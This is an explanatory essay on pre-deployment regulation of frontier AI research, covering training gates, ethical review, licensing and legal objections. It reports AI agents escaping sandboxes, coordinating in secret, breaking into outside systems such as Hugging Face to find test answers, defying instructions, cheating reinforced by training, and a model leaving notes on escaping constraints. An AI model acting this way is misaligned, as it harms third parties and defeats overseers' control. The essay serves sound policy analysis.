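# Regulating frontier AI research before deployment: ethical review, safety requirements and transparency

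## What happens before a frontier AI model is released, and where could a rule apply?

Regulating frontier AI research before deployment means placing conditions on the experiments and training that produce a new AI model, and on the company's own use of the model before anyone outside can buy or download it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares European, Californian, New York and proposed US federal rules for these models and finds that the rules concentrate on release, when a developer makes a model available to people outside the company (external deployment). By then the developer has made many of the decisions that affect safety, and its staff may have been working with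 the model for months.

### From the first experiments to release

Researchers begin work on a new model by training small models to compare data, designs and training methods, and they use the results to estimate how a much larger model would turn out. They also collect and filter the training data. Some of these choices already affect safety, since researchers can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. The small models typically just generate text on the company's own machines, with little access to other systems. Research teams and their managers can usually decide among themselves whether to continue, and outsiders seldom hear about it.

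Pretraining comes next. In this long first phase of training, a model learns to predict very large amounts of data. It takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. A training run is one planned episode of pretraining or later training. Engineers measure its size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the company's leadership presumably approves large runs, though companies publish little about how they make that decision. During pretraining, the model ordinarily has no tools and cannot act on anything. The dangers at this stage are that someone steals the model or that it develops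 abilities nobody predicted.

Post-training is later training, including reinforcement learning, that shapes the model's behaviour and skills. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. Developers train a model to write software or operate a computer by letting it repeatedly run code and use tools. Because the model is now taking actions, they keep it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted privileges. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI committed to training frontier models without live internet access, and to a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. A sandbox can fail, as on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI model in training exploited a flaw in the network's configuration of DNS, the internet's address book, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI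 then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The company policies surveyed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, schedule tests during training and before and after deployment. Testers often check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it needs additional safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra's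 system card, the public document that describes the model and its tests, is dated two days later.

Tests can do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models without their usual guardrails had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into a database at another company, Hugging Face, that held answers to the test. The public had never had access to those versions, as the news site Transformer noted in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

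Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for practical work, whether or not the public has access. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it more narrowly, as making a system available only to its developer, and Kwon and Casper do the same. The broader definition fits practice better, because staff can keep using a model after its release, sometimes in a version with fewer restrictions than customers get. For example, some companies keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request.

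The model gains much more access at this stage. IT之家 reported that OpenAI's employees can connect it to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, and its code and infrastructure. Stix and colleagues divided the possible permissions into read (the company's code and security procedures), write (the code that will train the next model) and execute (changing code or datasets without waiting for a person). They wrote in April 2025 that they had no public evidence of what companies actually allowed. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models wrote over 80% of its internal code.

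The company decides when to start and stop using a model internally. OpenAI paused internal use of an unreleased model, built to work alone for long periods, after it posted to public GitHub repositories despite instructions that confined it to Slack. OpenAI later restored limited use, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*. No law required OpenAI to pause or restore use. Transformer puts the delay between the incident and its disclosure at ten weeks or more.

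Release gives people outside the company access to the model. The developer can offer it through a website or a programming interface, which it can later switch off, or publish the model's parameters for download, which it cannot undo. At OpenAI, no public authority takes part in deciding which safeguards to apply. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

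### Where a gate could stand

A gate is a point where work may not continue until the developer has met stated conditions. There are four natural places for one.

| Gate | What a reviewer could know | What nobody can know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | Planned compute, data and methods; containment and security; results from smaller and earlier models | What the new model will be able to do |
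| At checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) during the run | Test results so far; logs of the model's conduct in the sandbox | What further training will add |
| Before internal deployment | Test results for a nearly finished model; the tools, data and permissions that staff intend to give it | How it behaves over months of real work |
| Before release | All of this, plus the record of internal use and the safeguards against misuse by customers | How outsiders will use, alter or attack it |

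Later reviews have more evidence to draw on but can prevent less. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, so a reviewer who saw the model only at release would have been too late to prevent any harm from internal use during that time. Stopping a project before the training run costs the company least, because it has not yet spent the money on training. But the reviewer must then predict how a large model will behave from evidence about smaller ones, and surprises occur when models are scaled up.

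OpenAI set itself an early gate of this kind in August 2026. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones about the model's behaviour and the strength of its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The run was part of post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when a model is used. A legislator who put a single gate before pretraining would therefore miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

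Reviewers at a gate also need a document to examine. One option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. A safety case is no more reliable than the tests behind it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance in tests does not reliably predict risk in real use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

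Oversight also depends on access. A regulator who receives a summary sees only what the developer chose to include. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and could check the logs. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for a first phase of this work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. OpenAI still decides which materials each assessment needs.

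### Four instruments

People who call for regulating AI research can mean quite different things. One is ethical review, in which a committee judges whether research is acceptable and how to reduce its harms. For example, a team might want to train a model to deceive so that it can study how deception arises, or to test a persuasive model on people who do not know they are talking to a machine. The committee can refuse, or require consent and a smaller study, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the sandbox will contain the model.

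A safety requirement is a condition on containment, security, testing or monitoring that the developer must meet, such as "no live internet connection during training". An engineer can check whether it is met, and it applies whatever the research is for. Meeting safety requirements is therefore weak evidence that a project would pass ethical review, and vice versa. A team could satisfy every containment rule while experimenting on unsuspecting people, and an ethics committee could approve a benign project whose model then gets out through a badly configured network.

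A transparency duty requires a developer to disclose information to a regulator or the public. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers should disclose information about the capabilities and usage of internally deployed models, and about the safety mitigations and governance around them. OpenAI already discloses some of this in the internal deployment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But a developer can meet a transparency duty and still have poor safeguards. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project made this complaint to Transformer about the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require companies to publish more about their safety practices without setting a minimum standard for those practices.

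Finally, a legislature could impose a limit or a ban. It could cap the size of training runs, or forbid a type of experiment however careful the team. It could also set a waiting period, a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new model to develop its successors. Such rules spare the regulator a hard judgement about each project, but they also stop projects that would have been harmless.

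Ethical review is easily overlooked. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an influential 2023 policy paper, named three building blocks for regulation: standards, registration and reporting, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. All three concern safety and the government's ability to monitor it. None involves a committee reviewing whether the research is acceptable in the first place.

### Licence and notification

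A government that wants to know about a training run in advance can require a licence or a notification. A licence requirement bars the developer from starting until the regulator agrees, while a notification duty lets it start once it has reported its plans, without waiting for a reply. A licensing office needs staff who can judge applications, and it shares the blame if it approves a run that goes badly. An office that takes notifications can begin with little more than a filing system, but it needs a separate legal power to intervene if a filing alarms its staff. Under halfway forms, the developer files its plans, waits for a set period, such as thirty days, and may then start unless the regulator objects.

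Helen Toner and Timothy Fist favoured notification after running a series of workshops in 2023 for two Washington think tanks. They thought a registry of planned and completed frontier models was feasible immediately. It would record training compute, key facts about data and design, test results and security practices. They judged it premature to require licences for training, because the field lacked mature practices for managing risk, agencies lacked expertise, and heavy duties would tempt developers to build systems that fell outside the rules. Toner sat on the board of OpenAI at the time, and staff from OpenAI and Microsoft served as technical contributors. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, so a licensing office would now have existing work to draw on. Reliable tests are still scarce, however, and a licence depends on them far more than a registry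 does.

Notification can also give regulators less information than the word suggests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, requires large developers to file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. Kwon and Casper point out that the filing identifies the company but not which models it is running internally or how capable they are.

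### Why research and deployment have no clean border

All of these instruments need a trigger, and the obvious one would be the point where research ends and deployment begins. That point is easy to find for ordinary products. A car, for example, has reached the market once it is in a showroom rather than on a test track.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing later AI systems, falls on both sides of the line between research and deployment. Suppose an engineer trying out an unreleased model asks it to fix a bug in the code that trains the next model, and the fix works. A month later, half the team relies on the model, somebody has given it permission to launch experiments by itself, and others are using records of its work to improve it further. The model is doing a job, which looks like deployment, but it is still under development and the job is research.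 Kwon and Casper add that the shift into deployment may not happen on any particular day. The model's permissions grow, and further training changes the model itself, in steps that each look too small to report.

Existing laws leave unclear when their rules apply to internal use. The California and New York statutes require large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a frontier model or use it "extensively internally", but neither statute defines "extensively". Readings of the EU's AI Act differ on whether it covers internal deployment. Kwon and Casper think it covers most internal deployment, with a narrow exception for systems that serve scientific research alone, whereas *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

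Wherever a rule draws the line around research, it will miss some risky work or burden some harmless work. If research is exempt and defined broadly, a company can run its most powerful model on its most sensitive work and call it research. With no exemption, a researcher might have to file papers before trying out an idea that comes to nothing. Kwon and Casper suggest asking instead how the model is used: whether the company relies on its work, whether it can access sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Those seem the right questions, but a regulator would mostly have to trust the developer's answers. Their alternative is a mechanical limit, such as applying the duties once a company has used a set amount of computing power to run a model. This is easier to verify but cruder, since a few hours of work on the next model's training code may matter more than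 a million routine queries.

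## Why regulate research and not only release?

Most product rules apply when a product reaches the market, because that is usually when it starts to affect strangers. Anyone who wants AI rules to start earlier has to show that a check at release would come too late or miss something important. The five main arguments for starting earlier differ in strength and support different kinds of rule.

### Harm before release

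The most direct argument runs as follows:

1. A powerful model can cause serious harm while it is still inside the company. Somebody might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might do damage itself during training or testing.
2. A rule that applies only at release cannot prevent harm that comes earlier.
3. Existing law and the company's own interests do not prevent enough of this harm.
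4. So the law should set conditions on the work before release.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The first and third need evidence, and there is much more of it for some kinds of harm than for others.

A company that finds its new model too dangerous to release still has the model on its servers, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out, and a thief could steal its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and can often remove its safeguards with a little further training. The same report put the cost of removing them as low as 200 dollars. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had used a supplier's systems to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared with only a small group of business partners (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized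 Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Unauthorised access of this kind is less serious than theft of the weights, because the company can cut it off.

The case for regulating research to prevent misuse by insiders is mostly hypothetical. Stix and colleagues describe an employee who uses an internal model for private ends, or who tampers with the next model's training so that it and its successors stay loyal to that employee. A disgruntled or bribed engineer could plausibly try either. But in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, the models themselves caused the harm, and no malicious employee was involved.

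### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident was the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, while OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models that it did not intend to release. The models ran as agents, meaning they carried out tasks with software tools, and OpenAI intended many of them to work in isolation. By late May, some had found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed after repairs.

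In the test that followed, models had to break into software and retrieve hidden data as proof, but some of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents seem to have been mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

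The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An OpenAI security alert led staff to the agents' activity on 19 July, and the company linked it to the attack a day later.

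Two people from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI. OpenAI set the range of dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigation did not cover events during training, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of how the behaviour first arose.

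An earlier intrusion took much longer to become public. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and accessed no personal health records (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five Australian government websites. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

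After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three victims and dates the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm.

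In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into the difference between the three models because the incidents were not a planned comparison.

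### What the incidents prove about rules on research

The incidents establish the first premise for harm caused by models' own actions. A model can harm outsiders before its release, even if the developer never plans to release it. A release rule would never have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Existing law applies to breaches that happen during research, but it is not enough on its own. Breaking into a computer is illegal whatever stage of development the software has reached, and victims can sue. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and the Australian government has been considering whether OpenAI broke its laws. But computer-crime statutes generally punish people who knowingly enter a system without permission. OpenAI says no human directed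 the attack, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent. A negligence claim fits better, but victims can bring one only if they know about the breach. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed their breaches. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. A duty to notify victims might supply much of what existing law lacks.

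A stronger reply is that these were failures of ordinary security. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own incidents, which it considers closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's alignment (how well its conduct matches what its developers intend). Much of what happened at OpenAI also fits this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs. OpenAI had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

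This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the incidents show that the research was unacceptable. Developers test whether models can break into computers because they need to know before release, and an ethics committee would probably have approved the test. It is a much weaker argument against safety requirements, which exist to make companies take ordinary precautions. OpenAI already had the monitoring tool, and a rule could have required the company to switch it on. Other rules would have helped less. For example, a requirement to validate sandboxes would have changed nothing, because OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents got out.

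OpenAI found problems in training as well as in security. Complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training had then reinforced it, the company found. OpenAI says this may have made the model more inclined to cheat in the later tests. If so, inspecting only the test environment would have missed part of the cause.

No catastrophe followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally badly aligned, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July incident shows that agents can coordinate and leave their assigned task, but not that they could do damage on that scale, or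 how soon. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* concluded that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical. That was a fair reading at the time, though OpenAI's later notices to more than 100 organisations make the incidents harder to dismiss as flukes, at least at OpenAI.

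### Faults that pass to later models

If a model used for automated AI research has a fault, its work could carry the fault into a successor, and testing the successor at release might not reveal it. On this argument, oversight has to begin when developers start using the earlier model for research.

Stix and colleagues are most concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In their scenario, a scheming model behaves well enough to pass its tests, and the company assigns it to research. The work gives it computing power and permissions, which it uses to influence its successor. Each generation then does more of the research, and people understand less of it. Transformer suggests that sabotage could be as mundane as fudging some numbers or burying an inconvenient result, which would be hard to catch in research where nobody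 knows the right answer in advance. It also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

Testing a new model before release can reveal a fault without tracing its source, and the developer has a strong incentive to look for sabotage because it would be harmed first. But tests may miss a fault that an earlier model hid on purpose, and current models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. An investigator who knew which model had worked on which parts of the training code would know where to look.

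There is less evidence for inherited faults than for intrusions. None of the incidents above shows a model damaging its successor. At OpenAI, cheating carried over from training to testing, which is a related problem, but it happened within the development of one model. METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforce misbehaviour, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. For now, the possibility of inherited faults is a reasonable argument for keeping records of what internal models do and monitoring their work, but justifying a waiting period would take more evidence.

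### Harm that nobody can repair or pay for

Liability law makes companies pay for the damage they cause, which gives them a reason to be careful. It works less well when the damage would exceed everything the company owns. Some argue that the law therefore has to act before harms of that size occur. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues this about AI developers, on the grounds that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody could do after a catastrophe.

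An AI company could lose far less from a disaster than the damage it causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company worth $100 billion is considering a training run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million. If it thinks only about money, it will spend no more than $100 million to remove the risk, which is a hundredth of the expected damage.

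This is a sound argument for acting in advance, but it does not establish how early to act. If the catastrophe would come from customers misusing a model, a strict check at release might be enough. The argument supports regulating research only if the irreversible step could happen before release. For example, a company cannot recall stolen weights, and it might be unable to shut down a model that had copied itself to outside servers.

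Sceptics can also point out that the losses so far have been ordinary ones that money can cover. Hugging Face, for example, had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The same reasoning would also justify restricting almost any technology if an imagined disaster were enough. The argument therefore depends heavily on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which nobody can reliably estimate for a training run.

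### Pressure to release a finished model

By the time a model is ready for release, the developer has spent a great deal of money on it and rivals are close behind, so its managers will be tempted to interpret doubtful test results favorably. A review before training would take place before they face that temptation.

The pressure to release a finished model comes more from the income the company would give up and the bills it still has to pay than from the money already spent, which is gone whether or not the model comes out. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. Such commitments make any delay expensive, including one before training, so an early review would not avoid the pressure entirely, but it would spare a regulator from having to block a finished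 product that customers are already waiting for.

Companies sometimes accept delays. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI held back training at what it called significant cost, but by then the harm to another company was public. This is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a worrying result that only its own staff had seen.

Stix and colleagues expect that developers will eventually have an incentive to withhold their best models rather than release them. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, its developer may gain more by keeping it than by selling access, since competitors could buy access too. They note that OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech generation system, in late 2022 and did not make it public until early 2024, though they regard that delay as commendable caution. If companies kept their best models for themselves, the argument about pressure to release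 would no longer hold, but a rule that applied only at release would never cover those models.

### Governments that learn too late

Governments need time to prepare for new AI abilities by fixing vulnerable computer systems or passing laws. Users, researchers and journalists report on a model once it is released, but not while it is used only inside the company that developed it. Governments therefore get advance warning only if developers tell them about models before release.

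Kwon and Casper contrast this with two older industries. US nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies give the regulator their trial plans and results before and during testing. Stix and colleagues add that progress in AI has so far been public and fairly predictable. If a company used AI to expand from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, progress could speed up just as outsiders became unable to see it. In the most speculative part of their case, they fear that a few people could accumulate enough power this way to disrupt democratic institutions.

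Governments also need information about incidents. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to notify people even when it has only partial information. US state laws might not have helped. Mackenzie Arnold, a policy researcher quoted by Transformer, thought that even the Hugging Face intrusion would seemingly not count as a reportable incident under the California, New York or Illinois statutes.

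One can accept all of this and still prefer notification to licences. OpenAI itself told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory incident reporting. But incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. To prepare for a new ability, a government would need test results from models that have not yet caused trouble, and developers have more reason to keep those results to themselves. The government would also need staff ready to act on them. OpenAI sent its Medicare warning to a publicly listed email address, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) later reported that officials' emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

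## What are the objections to regulating research?

Few critics of research rules defend what happened at Hugging Face. They object that lawmakers would regulate the wrong thing, that nobody could write good rules in advance, or that the rules would do more harm than they prevented. Most of these objections are much stronger against some kinds of rules than others. For example, someone who rejects a cap on the size of training runs may not object to a rule about sandboxes.

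| Objection | Against ethical review | Against safety requirements | Against limits and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm comes from uses, so regulate uses | Strong if a committee judges distant uses, weak if it judges harm to people in the study | Weak: models have done damage with no customer involved | Strong against caps based on size alone |
| Nobody can foresee what research leads to | Strong | Weak: a sandbox rule needs no forecast | Moderate: the legislature must guess where to draw the line |
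| Free inquiry and free speech | Strong if researchers need approval to publish | Weak | Strong for bans on publishing, weaker for limits on computing |
| Rules entrench large firms and empower one regulator | Moderate: depends on who appoints the committee | Moderate: compliance has fixed costs | Strong: a cap can freeze the current ranking |
| Review slows safety research | Moderate | Slight | Strong |
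| The work moves abroad | Slight if review is quick | Slight | Strong if one country acts alone |

### Regulate uses, not the technology

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, and he was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. In 2021 he told the news agency AFP that he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). He repeated this position more bluntly in January 2026, telling a group of British parliamentarians, "Do not regulate research and development." He did accept rules for any deployed system that may have a big effect on people's rights, as CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) reports. LeCun now runs his own AI company, AMI Labs.

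*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor in AI start-ups, compares AI to the electric motor. The motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car built around it is an application. A regulator can list what might go wrong with a blender, but not with a motor, because it could end up in almost anything. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, yet either could power machinery in a bioweapons lab, so horsepower is a poor measure of danger. Ng thinks training compute is a poor measure too. He would set duties according to the kind of application and the number of people it reaches, so a chat service with 100 million users would face more duties than a research project with 100 users.

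This approach has an obvious attraction for developers. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the debate, its advocates want to leave developers free to experiment without licences and thickets of technical standards. (Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves would regulate large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses.)

Ng's statement classes a model still being tested in a company's data centre as technology, because no end user can reach it yet. But the models that broke into other organisations in 2026 were at that stage. The motor analogy works for AI that does nothing until somebody builds it into a product, but it fails for agents that take actions while their developer is still testing them. Counting users fails for the same reason, since the research models behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers.

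In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun answers that the agents did what they had been asked to do, that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He may well be right, but preventable failures are a reason to have safety requirements, though LeCun does not draw that conclusion. One could also leave the repair to the company, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management. But OpenAI had a monitoring tool that it did not use, which makes it hard to believe that managers have enough reason to act on their own.

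Ng's position has shifted slightly. In a 2026 letter to readers, *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, he accepts that Anthropic's Mythos model created "a legitimate risk" because attackers might find software flaws before defenders could patch them. He approves of a White House order under which developers voluntarily share models with the government. He still fears overreaction, citing US states that require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for a living. His concession concerns attackers who misuse a capable model, and the letter does not discuss models that cause trouble in the laboratory.

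The objection is still a good argument against rules that treat size as a proxy for danger or ask a committee to imagine every future use of a general-purpose model. After 2026, it is no longer a good reason to leave research out of the law altogether.

### Nobody can foresee what research will lead to

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that no one can determine a model's risk from its capabilities and tests without seeing how it behaves in the world. Although everyone is capable of committing a crime, it argues, governments do not imprison everyone as a precaution, but regulate the act and make people liable for the harm. The piece discusses testing before deployment, and the difficulty is greater before training, when there is no model to test.

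Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, favours early action on AI risk but explains why the risk is hard to assess better than most opponents of regulation do. His *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) contrasts AI with nuclear power. Nuclear regulators can estimate probabilities because they are concerned with a limited set of failures that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. To judge whether a future AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, a reviewer would need to know which steps the model makes easier, for which people, and by how much, with no past cases to count. Karnofsky thinks well-grounded answers may be impossible to get until clearly dangerous systems exist, and that mature risk management could take decades.

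His solution is to borrow the way technology companies develop products. A company publishes a rough commitment, such as "if a model can do this, then we will add that safeguard", tries it out, and revises it as problems appear. This suits company policies better than statutes, because a legislature cannot revise a law every few months. But legislatures are also slow to pass a law in the first place. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and that California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. Amodei wanted transparency rules first and binding rules once the evidence was in, but he also expected "powerful AI" within one or two years. The binding rules would probably arrive too late if his forecast is right, though the sequence is sensible if he is wrong by a decade.

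The comparison with crime leaves out many ordinary laws. Governments do not imprison people for crimes they might commit, but they do require anyone who wants to fly a plane or handle explosives to qualify first, without predicting who will cause an accident.

The difficulty of reviewing research depends largely on what the reviewer has to predict. An ethics committee that had to decide whether a new training method would do more good than harm over ten years would mostly be guessing, and its guesses would reflect its members' opinions. A rule against live internet access during training needs no such forecast. Uncertainty about a model's abilities is the main reason to contain it, since an engineer who knew exactly what the model could do would need far fewer precautions. A committee can also limit itself to more immediate questions, such as whether the people in an experiment have agreed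 to take part.

### Freedom of inquiry and the First Amendment

In June 2026 the US government was blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. LeCun compared this to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). He was talking about access to finished models, but his objection applies more strongly to research, because an authority that decides which questions scientists may investigate can suppress answers it dislikes before anyone finds them.

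In the United States this is also a constitutional question, because the First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. The most relevant precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as an academic project and described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. US export law listed encryption software alongside weapons and required a licence to export it. Bernstein sued, arguing that the law kept him from freely teaching his algorithm, presenting it at conferences or publishing it. A district court agreed that his code was a form of speech (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025).

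The government appealed, in the case now known as *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for Bernstein, but it did not extend the protection to object code, the compiled version that instructs a machine and is not normally read by people. The case never reached the Supreme Court and left no binding precedent. Since then, according to Mark and Scher, courts have considered how much software communicates ideas and how much it simply performs a function.

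A researcher who publishes a paper and readable code for a new training method is in much the same position as Bernstein. A company that runs 100,000 chips for three months is in a different position, because it is operating machinery and nobody reads the result. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that it does not cover hardware. A limit on computing power or a rule about network access should therefore be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. A rule that banned a particular training algorithm would be harder to defend, especially if it also stopped researchers from describing the algorithm to each other.

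Lawyers call a rule that stops speech before it happens a prior restraint. Some people want the government to classify sensitive AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. Mark and Scher think a court would treat this as a classic prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They are more optimistic about approval schemes, in which a developer demonstrates safety to an agency before training or releasing a model, because courts have been more tolerant of licensing procedures with proper safeguards for the applicant. Congress would still have to pass a new law, because courts do not let agencies claim such large powers on their own, and ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for the technology.

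Mark and Scher support both kinds of restriction, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. A judge hearing a developer's challenge might be less willing than they are to accept approval schemes. Their doubts about classification are more persuasive because those doubts go against their preference.

Scientists have sometimes restricted themselves. Before and during the Second World War, physicists reportedly led by Leo Szilard held back results that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld paper indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. The physicists' secrecy was voluntary, so it raised no constitutional problem, but it shows that withholding research can have large effects.

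Frontier developers already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so it is hard for them to argue that a containment rule would damage the open exchange of ideas. University researchers have a much stronger case, and the courts have long protected academic freedom. Any scheme that required them to get permission to publish, whether from a security agency or a statutory ethics committee, would be highly vulnerable to legal challenge.

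### Large firms and a powerful regulator

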